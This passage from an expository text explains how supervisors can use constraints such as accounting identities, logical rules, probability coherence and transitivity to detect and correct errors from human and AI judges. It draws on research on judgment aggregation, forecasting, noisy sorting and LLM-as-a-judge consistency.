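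These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent. A judge who mistakes a wolf for a dog will probably also get both comparisons involving that photograph wrong. The three wrong answers are then consistent with each other, so the constraint doesn't reveal the error. One group of people should therefore answer the direct questions and another the comparisons, although this fails if the photograph misleads everyone.

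The same counting applies to numbers when most are exactly right and a few are wrong. In the table of sales by region and quarter from the previous section, one wrong entry breaks a row total and a column total, which together show where it is. The smallest error that leaves every total unchanged affects four entries at the corners of a rectangle, raising two diagonally opposite entries and lowering the other two by the same amount. Since d = 4, the totals reveal that there is an error whenever up to three entries are wrong, and they allow the supervisor to correct it if only one is.

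### When the constraint is false

All of this assumes that the truth satisfies the constraint. If it doesn't, At − b is not zero, and the residual is the sum of the rule's error and the judge's:

Ay − b = (At − b) + Ae.

If the company paid 12 in tax and the rule omits it, correct figures of 100 for revenue, 60 for costs and 28 for profit leave a residual of 12. The residual would be the same if the judge had overstated revenue by 12. Reconciliation then removes it by adjusting all three correct figures. Leaks, unrecorded pipes and transactions outside the books have the same effect. Greg Stanley and Associates classify incorrect constraints as gross errors for this reason, and warn that reconciled estimates can then be worse than the raw data.

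Collecting more judgments of the same kind does not show whether the rule or the judges are wrong. If 16 accurate judges examined this company, their average would still have a residual of about 12, and the chi-square test would reject it decisively. A systematic error shared by all the judges could produce the same result.

*When to Trust the BIM* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies this ambiguity in robots that find their position by comparing laser scans with a digital building plan. If the scan and the plan disagree by 20 cm, the builders may have put the room in a slightly different place, or the robot may have misjudged its own position. Inside a single room, both errors would produce exactly the same scan, so scanning that room again doesn't help. The robot can tell the errors apart if it sees a wall outside the door, which gives it an independent reference.

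The method is designed to name a cause only when the evidence can distinguish between the possible explanations. In 7,200 simulated cases where the evidence could not do so, the method still named a cause in 120 and was wrong once. A comparison method that gave the same number of answers was wrong 38 times. In 5,600 cases where the evidence was sufficient, the method named a cause in 5,574 and was always right. In the company example, a tax return or bank statement that the judges had not used would serve the same purpose as the wall outside the door.

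A supervisor who lacks such evidence can treat the rule as a soft constraint by adding an unknown omitted amount to it. Suppose this amount has an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 7, the same as the standard deviation that the judge's own errors give the residual. Reconciliation then attributes half of the residual of 12 to the omitted amount and moves each figure by 2 instead of 4. This halves both the damage done if the rule is false and the correction made if it is true.

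### An audit of hand-written rules

People can also introduce false constraints when they turn written policies into formal rules. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, examined this in systems that decide who may do what with an organisation's documents and other resources. In the design they studied, a trained model makes the decisions, but a small trusted program refuses any request that matches a prohibition on a fixed list, so each prohibition is a hard constraint on the model's output.

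Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati call a prohibition sound if it covers no request that the organisation's full policy grants. The policy therefore defines the right answer for this test. The people or models writing the prohibitions saw only a prose description of the policy, not its formal rules. The researchers then checked each prohibition against every possible request, and the largest policy had 794,250 of them. Their main results concern sentences that explicitly state a restriction, such as "only members of this group may do this".

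| Writer | Unsound prohibitions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One of the audit's authors | 16 of 23 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 | 0.58 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 | 0.66 |

The three language models were the independent writers, and their rates ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. The author's rate is weaker evidence because the author had also seen the results of the checks.

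Most of the unsound prohibitions came from reading a local restriction as a universal one. One policy states that only members of the sales department can send, view or search invoices, but another rule in it lets auditors read invoices. A different rule allowed 97% of the requests that the prohibitions wrongly covered. Limiting each prohibition to the organisation named in its section repaired just 11 of 79, because the word "only" usually applied to a smaller subsection. If the trusted program had enforced the four writers' lists unchecked, it would have refused between 16% and 78% of the requests that the two policies grant.

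Of the 113 prohibitions that the models wrote, 12 covered no request. One restricted registered private recipients, but all 16 private recipients in the data were unregistered. Such a rule is sound, because it never refuses a legitimate request, but it cannot catch an error. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati therefore recommend reporting how many requests each rule covers as well as whether it is sound.

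The audit does not establish how often constraints in general are false. Only two of the five policies contained explicit restrictions, and the rates are not presented as an estimate of how common the problem is. All three models come from Anthropic and may share weaknesses, and the author was the only human writer who took part. The rates also have little bearing on conservation of mass or the arithmetic of totals, which nobody has to infer from a policy document. However, the accounting rule that omits tax fails for a similar reason to the rule about invoices. Each holds in a limited setting and is wrong when applied outside it.

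A supervisor who cannot check every case can test a rule on a sample of the cases it covers, with an expert deciding the right answer for each. The author's version of the invoice prohibition covers 61,932 possible requests, of which the policy grants 6,489. A random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one request that the policy grants. Rare exceptions are much harder to find. Another unsound prohibition covers 6,400 requests, of which the policy grants only 20, and a sample of 30 would miss all of them 91% of the time.

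## Logical consistency: combining votes and probabilities

Some of the rules a supervisor knows are logical rather than arithmetical. Suppose a program is acceptable if and only if it does what the user wanted and is safe to run. A reviewer who calls the program both acceptable and unsafe has made a mistake, and the supervisor can see this without reading the code. But if several reviewers vote on each question separately, the majority can break the rule even though every reviewer obeys it.

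### Consistent judges with an inconsistent majority

Three reviewers examine the program and answer as follows.

| | Does what the user wanted | Safe to run | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two questions are the premises and the third is the conclusion. Pigozzi and Hartmann, in *Merging judgments and the problem of truth-tracking*, credit the law professors Lewis Kornhauser and Larry Sager with first identifying the problem, in court cases where a defendant is liable only if two conditions hold. The problem is now called the discursive dilemma.

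All three reviewers obey the rule, so the rule does not show which of them, if any, is right. Each reviewer worked out the third answer from the first two, as a judge might calculate profit by subtracting costs from revenue. The votes on the conclusion therefore add no information to the votes on the premises.

There are three common ways to get a consistent result:

- **Premise voting** takes the majority on each premise and derives the conclusion. Here it accepts the program.
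- **Conclusion voting** counts only the answers to the last question. It rejects the program, without saying what is wrong with it.
- **The nearest consistent set** is the one that requires the fewest changes to the reviewers' answers.

In this example the third method produces a tie. Adopting any one reviewer's answers requires changing two answers from each of the other reviewers, four in total, while answering "no" to everything requires changing five. Pigozzi and Hartmann give a case with seven judges, in which three answer like reviewer 1, two like reviewer 2 and two like reviewer 3. Answering "yes" to all three questions then requires eight changes and every other consistent set of answers requires at least ten, so the method selects the three "yes" answers and the result is to accept.

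### Which method is right more often

*Democracy and Argument* (Bovens and Rabinowicz) compared the first two methods under the assumptions of Condorcet's theorem. Each judge is right about each premise with probability p, independently of the other judges and of the other premise, and then derives the conclusion correctly. *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* (Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, 2009) added the nearest consistent set to the comparison. The next table uses the 2009 paper's model to give the probability that the group reaches the right conclusion when p = 0.65 and each premise is true half the time. Ties count as rejections.

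| Number of judges | Premise voting | Nearest consistent set | Conclusion voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.1% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| 3 | 75.8% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| 11 | 86.2% | 83.7% | 81.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Conclusion voting eventually gets worse as the group grows. When both premises are true, a judge accepts the conclusion only if they judge both premises correctly, which has probability p² = 0.42. Most judges therefore reject an acceptable program, and adding judges makes a majority for rejection more likely. A very large group rejects every program, and is right 75% of the time only because three of the four combinations of true and false premises make the program unacceptable.

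Hartmann and colleagues prove that, with enough judges, each method is almost always right if p is above a threshold. Conclusion voting requires p² > ½, or p above 0.707. The nearest consistent set accepts the conclusion if, for each premise, the share of judges who accept the premise and the share who accept the conclusion add up to more than one. In a large group this requires p + p² > 1, or p above 0.618. Premise voting only requires p above 0.5.

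Conclusion voting can still be better in small groups. With three judges and premises that are true half the time, it beats premise voting whenever p is between 0.5 and about 0.71. Bovens and Rabinowicz explain that conclusion voting more often reaches the right answer for the wrong reasons. For example, a judge who mistakes a useful but unsafe program for a safe but useless one will still correctly reject it. This matters most when the judges are few and unreliable and the premises are rarely true.

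If the group also has to be right about the premises, premise voting is always at least as good. Whenever most judges are right about both premises, a majority must be right about each one, but the reverse does not hold. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, prove more generally that if p is above 0.5, premise voting is the most likely of all unbiased methods to get every answer right, whatever the size of the group. A method is unbiased if, when every judge's answer on a premise reverses and nothing else changes, the group's answer on that premise also reverses.

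Hartmann and Sprenger first assume that all consistent sets are equally likely. The best choice is then the set that the votes support most strongly. Because the errors are independent, this is the set with the majority's answer on each premise. They then show that the accuracy of an unbiased method does not depend on how likely each set was beforehand, so premise voting is also best when the sets are not equally likely.

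In Pigozzi and Hartmann's simulations with three judges, choosing the nearest consistent set did better than premise voting, which seems to contradict this. However, they counted a tie as a success if the right set was among those tied. In the three-reviewer example, that would credit the method with finding the truth when it had only narrowed four possibilities to three.

A supervisor may worry more about accepting an unsafe program than about rejecting a good one. Hartmann and colleagues tested this case with 11 judges, p = 0.7 and premises that were true 70% of the time. Even when a false acceptance was weighted twice as heavily as a false rejection, premise voting gave the best results.

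All these results are theorems or simulations, and they depend on errors being independent. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) calls voter independence a "notoriously violated" assumption. Reviewers may also decide first whether they like the program and then answer the premises to match. Giving each premise to a different group of reviewers would prevent this.

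The result can also depend on how the supervisor divides the question. Suppose a program is safe exactly when it either never uses the network or encrypts everything it sends. One reviewer believes only the first statement, another believes only the second, and a third believes neither. A majority rejects each statement, so voting on the statements separately leads to the verdict that the program is unsafe, even though two of the three reviewers think it is safe. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out this instability and leave it as an open problem.

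### Making probabilities coherent

The dilemma arises only when the supervisor rounds the reviewers' average opinions to yes or no, as a majority vote does. If "yes" counts as a probability of 1 and "no" as 0, the three reviewers' averages are 2/3 for each premise and 1/3 for the conclusion. These averages are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. If two statements each have probability 2/3, the probability that both are true can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3.

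Averages of coherent probabilities are always coherent if every judge answers every question, but this can fail if some judges skip questions. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, give an example with two events:

| | First event | Second event | Both events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.75 | 0.20 | No answer |
| Bob | 0.60 | No answer | 0.40 |
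| Chris | No answer | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.675 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Each person's judgments are coherent, but the average probability that both events happen is higher than the average probability that the second event happens. A single person's judgments are also often incoherent.

The psychologist Daniel Osherson and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi proposed the coherent approximation principle, which replaces the stated probabilities with the coherent set that has the smallest total squared difference from them. This is reconciliation with equal weights, applied to probabilities.

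Suppose a student gives a probability of 0.7 that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, 0.4 that Buzz Aldrin was, and 0.8 that it was one or the other. Only one of them can have been first, so the first two numbers should add up to the third, but they exceed it by 0.3. To get the nearest coherent probabilities, we split this excess equally, lowering the first two numbers by 0.1 each and raising the third by 0.1, which gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9.

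The true values are 1, 0 and 1, so the total squared error falls from 0.29 to 0.26. The projection theorem implies that it would have fallen by the same 0.03 if Aldrin had been first, or if neither man had. But the correction lowers the probability for Armstrong, which was already too low.

The principle can also combine a panel's forecasts, even if some people skipped questions. The result is the coherent set of forecasts nearest to all the answers together, which is the ordinary average if everyone is coherent and answers the same questions. Finding that set exactly can take impractically long when many events are linked, so Predd and colleagues repeatedly correct small groups of related forecasts, such as "both events happen" and its two parts. In theory, no correction increases the total squared error, whatever happens. Their method processed 1,598 forecasts in about ten seconds, while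 an earlier method took several hours.

### Coherence and averaging in forecasts

Predd and colleagues tested the method on five sets of human forecasts. Students at Rice University predicted share prices and economic indicators, basketball fans predicted events in two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners answered questions about house prices and pollution. Each person gave probabilities for 10 simple events and 24 combinations of two events. The table gives the average squared error, where 0 is perfect and someone who always answered 0.5 would score 0.25.

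| Forecasts | People | Original | Made coherent | Averaged | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First basketball game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second basketball game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| House prices and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

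Making each person's forecasts coherent reduced the error by 9% to 19%. Averaging alone reduced it by 7% to 26%, and helped more than coherence in four of the five cases. Doing both reduced it by 16% to 31%. In every case except share prices, this was less than the sum of the two separate gains, probably because the two steps partly remove the same errors. Making the averaged forecasts coherent reduced the remaining error by 14% for share prices but by only 3% to 7% in the other cases. The share-price questions involved 30 simple events instead of 10, so fewer people judged each one, which probably left more error to correct.

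Making forecasts coherent cannot increase their total squared error, so these reductions do not show that coherence helps separate true statements from false ones. Predd and colleagues therefore also measured the average probability given to events that happened, minus the average given to events that did not. No theorem guarantees that this gap will grow, but making each person's forecasts coherent widened it in all five datasets, for example from 0.064 to 0.109 for share prices. Combining the whole panel's forecasts did not consistently widen it further.

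### The intelligence analysts

In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked 50 British intelligence analysts to estimate the probabilities that a detained man in a fictitious case belonged to each of four tribes. He belonged to exactly one of them. The analysts received the size of each tribe, the frequency of 12 characteristics in it, and a description of the man. Assuming the characteristics were independent within each tribe, the researchers calculated the correct probabilities as 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31.

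Half the analysts had learned a standard method for weighing hypotheses and used it on the case. Their four probabilities added up to 1.77 on average, compared with 1.54 for the others. The analysts also estimated the probability that the man was friendly and the probability that he was hostile, and those two added up to almost exactly 1. Many people keep two complementary probabilities consistent but not four, so a supervisor will find more errors by asking for all four.

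On average, an estimate differed from the correct probability by 0.23. Making each analyst's four estimates coherent reduced this average absolute error to 0.15, and then averaging the estimates across all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09, a total reduction of 61%.

Averaging alone could not have achieved this. The analysts' probabilities summed to about 1.65 on average, so the average estimates were too high by about 0.16 per tribe. Adding more analysts would not have reduced the error of the averaged estimates below that level. Requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 removes this shared error without any expert labels.

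However, most of the gain did not come from the analysts' knowledge of the case. When Mandel and colleagues applied the same procedure to random numbers, making them coherent reduced their error from 0.33 to 0.21, almost the same proportion as for the analysts. Someone who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe a probability of 0.25 would have had an error of 0.135, lower than the typical analyst's after correction. The average of all 50 analysts had a lower error still, 0.09. Averaging more analysts also improved the ranking of the four tribes, while averaging more random numbers did not.

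### Giving coherent judges more weight

A supervisor can also use incoherence to decide whom to trust. A common formula, which Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, attribute to Wang and colleagues (2011), gives each judge the weight

w = e^(−βι),

where ι is the distance between the judge's original probabilities and the nearest coherent set. A perfectly coherent judge has a weight of 1, and β determines how fast the weight falls as incoherence grows. In the moon example, ι is √0.03, or about 0.17, so with β = 5 the student's weight would be 0.42. With β = 0, everyone counts equally.

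Predd and colleagues found that coherence weighting improved sports and economic forecasts, and Wang and colleagues later applied it to forecasts of the 2008 US presidential election. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that such methods have improved accuracy by more than 30% compared with a simple average.

Some of that gain may come from making the judgments coherent, and some from the weights. Collins and colleagues separated the two effects by first making all the judgments coherent and then comparing weighted with unweighted averages. They reanalysed a 2013 experiment by Karvetski and colleagues, in which 58 psychology students judged statements on 60 topics, including the moon landing. For each topic, the students gave probabilities that statement A was true, that A was false, that a rival statement B was true, and that either A or B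 was true.

In simulated groups drawn from these students, coherence weighting reduced the average absolute error by up to 21.4%. Ordinary averaging can't reduce that measure here. For example, if a statement is true, estimates of 0.6 and 0.8 have errors of 0.4 and 0.2, and their average of 0.7 has an error of 0.3, which is the mean of the two errors. The entire reduction therefore came from giving coherent students more weight.

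For the intelligence analysts, however, coherence weighting did slightly worse than counting everyone equally. One possible reason is that the check only tested whether four probabilities added up to 1, which an analyst can achieve without knowing anything about the man's tribe.

### Why coherence might indicate accuracy

Collins and colleagues distinguish two reasons why coherent people might be more accurate.

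On the causal route, following the rules of probability produces the right answer. The evidence for this comes from experiments by Wu and colleagues (2017), in which 2,858 people estimated probabilities about two fictional species of turtle. Suppose that 60% of the turtles belong to the first species, and that a certain gene occurs in 50% of that species and 25% of the other. The share of all turtles with the gene must be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 40%. Anyone who accepts the given figures and combines them coherently will get the right answer. In these experiments, coherence weighting reduced the error by up to 38% compared with a simple average.

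On the diagnostic route, coherence is a sign of knowledge. Someone who knows that Armstrong was the first person on the moon will give a probability of 1 for Armstrong, 0 for Aldrin and 1 for one or the other. These answers are coherent even if the person has never thought about the rule that connects them. Someone who is guessing has to remember their earlier answers and make the later ones fit.

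The diagnostic route works better when coherence is hard to achieve without knowledge. In one of Karvetski and colleagues' experiments, students answered all the questions about a topic together. In the other, they answered questions on the other topics before returning to the same one. Weighting helped more when the questions were spread out. With pairs of students, it beat the simple average in at least 82% of simulations, compared with at least 59% when the questions were grouped.

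Suppose, for example, that 20% of judges know the answer and are always coherent. If the related questions appear together, perhaps 60% of the other judges will also be coherent, so only 29% of the coherent judges will know the answer. If spreading out the questions cuts that 60% to 10%, the share of coherent judges who know the answer rises to 71%.

A supervisor who wants to use the causal route should instead make the connections between the questions as clear as possible, because anything that helps people reason coherently should also make them more accurate.

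### Coherent answers without knowledge

Some people's answers are coherent because they have no opinion. A student who answers 0.5 for both "A is true" and "A is false" satisfies the rule that the two must add up to 1. Karvetski and colleagues got better results when they left this rule out and used only the rule that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive statements, A and B, must add up to the probability of "A or B". A student who answers 0.5 to all three of those questions violates this rule, because the first two answers add up to 1.

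The turtle experiments show how such answers can reduce accuracy. Four of the 2,858 participants gave 0.5 for every estimate, which is coherent but had an average error of about 0.25. Collins and colleagues found that with a very steep weighting (β = 100), increasing the group from 25 to 100 people made the results slightly worse in one version of the task. Larger groups were more likely to include one of these four people, whose answers were weighted as if they came from a perfect judge. The weighted estimates were still usually more accurate than a simple average. Collins and colleagues recommend moderate weights for large groups, or steep weights for groups of about 10 to 25.

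People who are confident but wrong are harder to identify. Someone who is certain that Aldrin was first will answer 0, 1 and 1, which is just as coherent as the right answer. The formula would give this person a weight of 1, and the hesitant student, who thought Armstrong was more likely, a weight of 0.42. On the general-knowledge questions, steeper weighting reduced the average error but was slightly less likely to beat a simple average, because it sometimes favoured people who were coherent, certain and wrong.

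In several earlier studies, between 1987 and 1994, George Wright and colleagues found no consistent correlation between coherence and accuracy, and concluded that coherent people might not be more accurate than others. Collins and colleagues reply that these studies had too few participants to detect a moderate correlation. They also criticise the measures because the accuracy score added up errors in both directions, while the coherence score let them cancel out. A person whose probabilities added up to 1.2 on one question and 0.8 on another could therefore appear perfectly coherent.

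These objections show only that the early studies could have missed a connection. More recent studies have found correlations. Mellers and colleagues tested superforecasters, the most accurate 2% of participants in a large forecasting tournament. On tests of coherence and other aspects of judgment, the superforecasters did as well as or better than ordinary forecasters and undergraduates. But they also scored higher than the average forecaster on intelligence tests, so intelligence could explain both their accuracy and their coherence.

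Collins and colleagues' results suggest that a person's coherence on one topic does little to predict their accuracy on others. When they weighted the students' answers on each topic by each student's coherence on the other 59, the gains were small if the related questions were spread out and almost disappeared if they were together. The same approach worked better with the turtles, where both sets of questions required the same kind of calculation. For factual questions, a supervisor should therefore measure coherence on the topic being judged.

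## Rankings: what transitivity adds to noisy comparisons

People who cannot grade an answer on a scale can often say which of two answers is better. If the answers have a single true order, their ranking must be transitive, meaning that if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C. A supervisor can apply this constraint without knowing the order.

### How much an order rules out

A list of n items contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns of answers, but only n! of them fit a ranking. For four items, 24 of the 64 patterns do. For ten items, about 3.6 million of 35 trillion do, so a random pattern would fit a ranking about once in ten million tries.

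Violations of transitivity are easy to find. According to *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026), a complete set of comparisons fits an order exactly when it contains no cycle of three, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and a judge gets one of the six comparisons wrong.

| The wrong answer | Cycles | What the supervisor can infer |
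|---|---|---|
| D above A | A, B, D and A, C, D | Reversing this answer is the only single change that removes both cycles |
| C above A | A, B, C | One of three answers is wrong |
| D above B | B, C, D | One of three answers is wrong |
| B above A, C above B, or D above C | None | Nothing, because the answers fit another order |

The minimum distance is therefore only 1. A wrong answer about two items with k others between them creates k cycles, so a mistake about neighbours creates none. Neighbours make up 2/n of all pairs, which is half for four items and 2% for a hundred.

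If the judge is right 80% of the time, independently on each pair, all six answers are right 26% of the time. A set of answers passes the transitivity check 57% of the time, and 46% of the sets that pass are entirely right. The rule that exactly one of four options is true did much better, raising the share of entirely correct sets from 41% to 84%. Real judges make most of their mistakes on items that are close together, where a transitivity check is least likely to catch them, but those mistakes do the least damage to the ranking.

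A standard measure of consistency goes back to the statisticians Kendall and Smith. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, define it as

ζ = 1 − T/T_max, with T = C(n,3) − Σ C(sᵢ,2),

where T is the number of cycles of three, T_max is the largest number that n items can produce, and sᵢ is the number of items that item i beats. The formula for T works because every triple without a cycle has exactly one item that beats the other two. With four items T_max is 2, so the single mistake "D above A" gives ζ = 0, while the single mistake "B above A" gives ζ = 1.

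A judge with a systematic error can also score 1, because someone who always prefers the longer text never produces a cycle. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that length influenced the AI judges they tested in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Before the researchers equalised lengths, the longer of two summaries won 74% of the decided comparisons.

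### Sorting with unreliable answers

A supervisor who relies on transitivity does not need to ask about every pair. If the judge never errs, standard methods sort n items with about n log₂ n comparisons. For a thousand items, that is about 10,000 comparisons instead of 499,500.

Now suppose that each answer is wrong with probability p, below one half, and that the supervisor can ask the same question again and get an independent answer. Repeating every comparison about log n times and taking the majority would work, but it multiplies the cost by log n. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, credit Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal (1994) with a method that avoids this and needs only a constant multiple of n log n. Gu and Xu then prove the exact constant. For large n, the number of comparisons needed to get the whole order right almost certainly is

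[1/I(p) + 1/((1−2p) log₂((1−p)/p))] × n log₂ n, where I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1−p) log₂(1−p).

Here I(p) is the information in one answer, in bits. Specifying an order takes about n log₂ n bits, which explains the term 1/I(p). The other term is roughly the number of comparisons needed to check every pair of neighbours, since only a direct comparison can show which of two neighbours comes first.

For a thousand items, the formula gives about 23,000 comparisons if 10% of answers are wrong, 44,000 if 20% are, and 104,000 if 30% are. Without transitivity, the supervisor would have to settle each pair separately, which by a similar estimate would take almost four million comparisons at a 10% error rate.

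Asking someone to compare the same pair again helps only if the new answer is independent of the old one, and a person who misjudged a pair once may well do so again. With one answer per pair, nobody can reliably recover the exact order, because the order of any two neighbours depends on a single unreliable answer. *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) proves that the supervisor can still come close by choosing the order that contradicts the fewest answers. If the errors are independent, the average item lands within a fixed number of places of its true position, however long the list is, and the worst-placed item in a list of n items is off by at most a constant multiple of log n places. A version of the method needs only a constant multiple of n log n comparisons.

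These guarantees require the method to choose its comparisons well. For pairs picked at random, *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) proves that N comparisons are enough to place every item within about n²/N positions of its true rank, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This comes close to Braverman and Mossel's result only when N is comparable to the total number of pairs.

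### Fewer questions about duplicate records

Transitivity also applies to judging whether two records describe the same thing, such as "iPad 2" and "iPad Two". If record 1 matches record 2 and record 2 matches record 3, then record 1 matches record 3. If record 1 matches record 2 but record 2 does not match record 3, then record 1 does not match record 3. Two non-matches don't determine whether the remaining pair matches, so it is better to ask about the most likely matches first.

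*Leveraging Transitive Relations for Crowdsourced Joins* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2014) tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A program first discarded the pairs that were unlikely to match. Workers then judged either all the remaining pairs or only those whose answers did not follow from earlier answers. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. In the table, precision is the share of reported matches that are real, recall is the share of real matches found, and the F-measure combines the two.

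| Records and method | Batches of 20 pairs | Hours | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications, all pairs | 1,465 | 755 | 68.8% | 95.0% | 79.8% |
| Publications, with transitivity | 52 | 32 | 63.0% | 90.5% | 74.3% |
| Products, all pairs | 158 | 22 | 95.7% | 68.9% | 80.1% |
| Products, with transitivity | 144 | 30 | 94.7% | 68.8% | 79.7% |

The saving depends on the number of duplicates. One publication had 102 records, which form 5,151 pairs, but 101 answers are enough to link them all. Most products had few duplicates, so transitivity saved only 9% of the batches. The work also took longer because some questions had to wait for earlier answers.

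Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to wrong answers that spread by deduction. For example, one false match between a group of 10 records and a group of 20 produces 200 false matches. Deduction also removes the redundant answers that could have exposed the mistake, because 102 matching records need only 101 answers, which leaves none to check the others. A supervisor could use some of the saved batches to ask workers about pairs whose answers already follow from others. Checking 1,000 such pairs in the publication data would have added 50 batches to the 52, still far below the 1,465 needed without deduction.

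### Preferences that cycle without any error

So far the items have had a true order, but preferences that depend on several qualities may not have one. Suppose a judge compares three answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and prefers whichever wins on two of these qualities. The scores come from *TAME* (2026), which proposes a rule for accepting changes to self-improving AI systems; the quality names are added for illustration.

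| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Answer C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer is better on more criteria. B beats A on clarity and brevity, C beats B on accuracy and brevity, and A beats C on accuracy and clarity. These preferences form a cycle, but the judge has made no mistake, so a supervisor who reverses one of them to remove the cycle introduces an error. A system that kept replacing its current answer with the preferred one would cycle through all three forever, even though they have the same average score.

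The same thing can happen in a group, with people in place of qualities. If three people rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox. As in the discursive dilemma, consistent individuals produce an inconsistent majority. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) also found widespread cycles in real test results when it compared language models by which one did better on a majority of accuracy and efficiency measures.

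### How often human and AI judgments cycle

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had two groups of five professional designers compare AI-generated designs, with four designs for each prompt. None of the individual designers' published comparisons contained a cycle, perhaps partly because the designers kept choosing until their ranking was settled. But the majority choices of each group contained a cycle on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. If five people ranked the designs at random, their majority choices would contain a cycle on 21% of prompts. Majority choices in other groups of five contained cycles 11% of the time for kinds of sushi, 15% for films and 6% for photo-style images.

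Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common order and add individual noise to it, since opposing camps with firm tastes would have produced more cycles than chance. The cycles alone are modest evidence for this, because on five of the nine criteria the 80 prompts were too few to distinguish the cycle rate from that of random rankings.

Individual AI judges also produce cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo on comparisons of three models' answers to the same instructions. Its preferences cycled on 4.0% of instructions when the models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when all three were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo cycled on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin tosses would give. On the long answers in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), the rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for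 Gemini-2.5.

A low average rate of cycles can hide many documents with inconsistent judgments. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On average, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples cycled, but 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle. Replacing each judge's answers with the ranking that contradicted the fewest of them did not consistently bring the result closer to the human ranking. Gupta and Kumar therefore suggest using cycles to choose which documents people should check.

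Many of the cycles come from judges whose verdict depends on which text they see first. Zarei and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and kept only triples in which the judge chose the same winner both times for every pair. At most 1.7% of these cycled, but in the worst cases only 117 to 161 of 800 triples qualified. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order, and found no strict cycles for any of six models.

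Brocai and Becker also found that the rate of inconsistent triples predicted accuracy poorly. When Google's small Gemma-3-4B compared school texts for readability, it gave the same verdict whichever text came first for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two models' rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' (0.68 and 0.69). Gemma's usable verdicts were mostly about texts that differed widely, and those verdicts determine most of a ranking. Across all the models and both sets of texts, consistency on such pairs was the only measure that reliably predicted accuracy.

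*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning can make an LLM judge's pairwise comparisons more accurate but less transitive.

### What a single score leaves out

Developers usually summarise comparisons by giving each item one score. In the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that item i beats item j is 1/(1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ)), where θᵢ and θⱼ are their scores. Scores always form an order, so the model cannot represent a cycle.

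For the three people in Condorcet's paradox, the best fit gives A, B and C equal scores and predicts an even split on every pair, although each real split is two to one. If nobody has compared A with C, the model learns that A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 2/3, and predicts that A would beat C with probability 4/5. The true figure is 1/3. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a similar example to show that an AI system trained on such scores would always choose A. If the missing pair were A and B, it would choose B.

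In practice, giving each model a single score often loses little information. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analysed 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. It estimated that, after allowing for random variation, a single score per model loses about 0.0013 bits per comparison, while a vote can carry up to one bit.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) studied 1.8 million votes from the same site and found a larger error when people compared versions of the same model. These votes were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted, probably because people comparing near-copies look only at the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the scores are good enough for ranking these models, but they understate how clearly people prefer one version to another.

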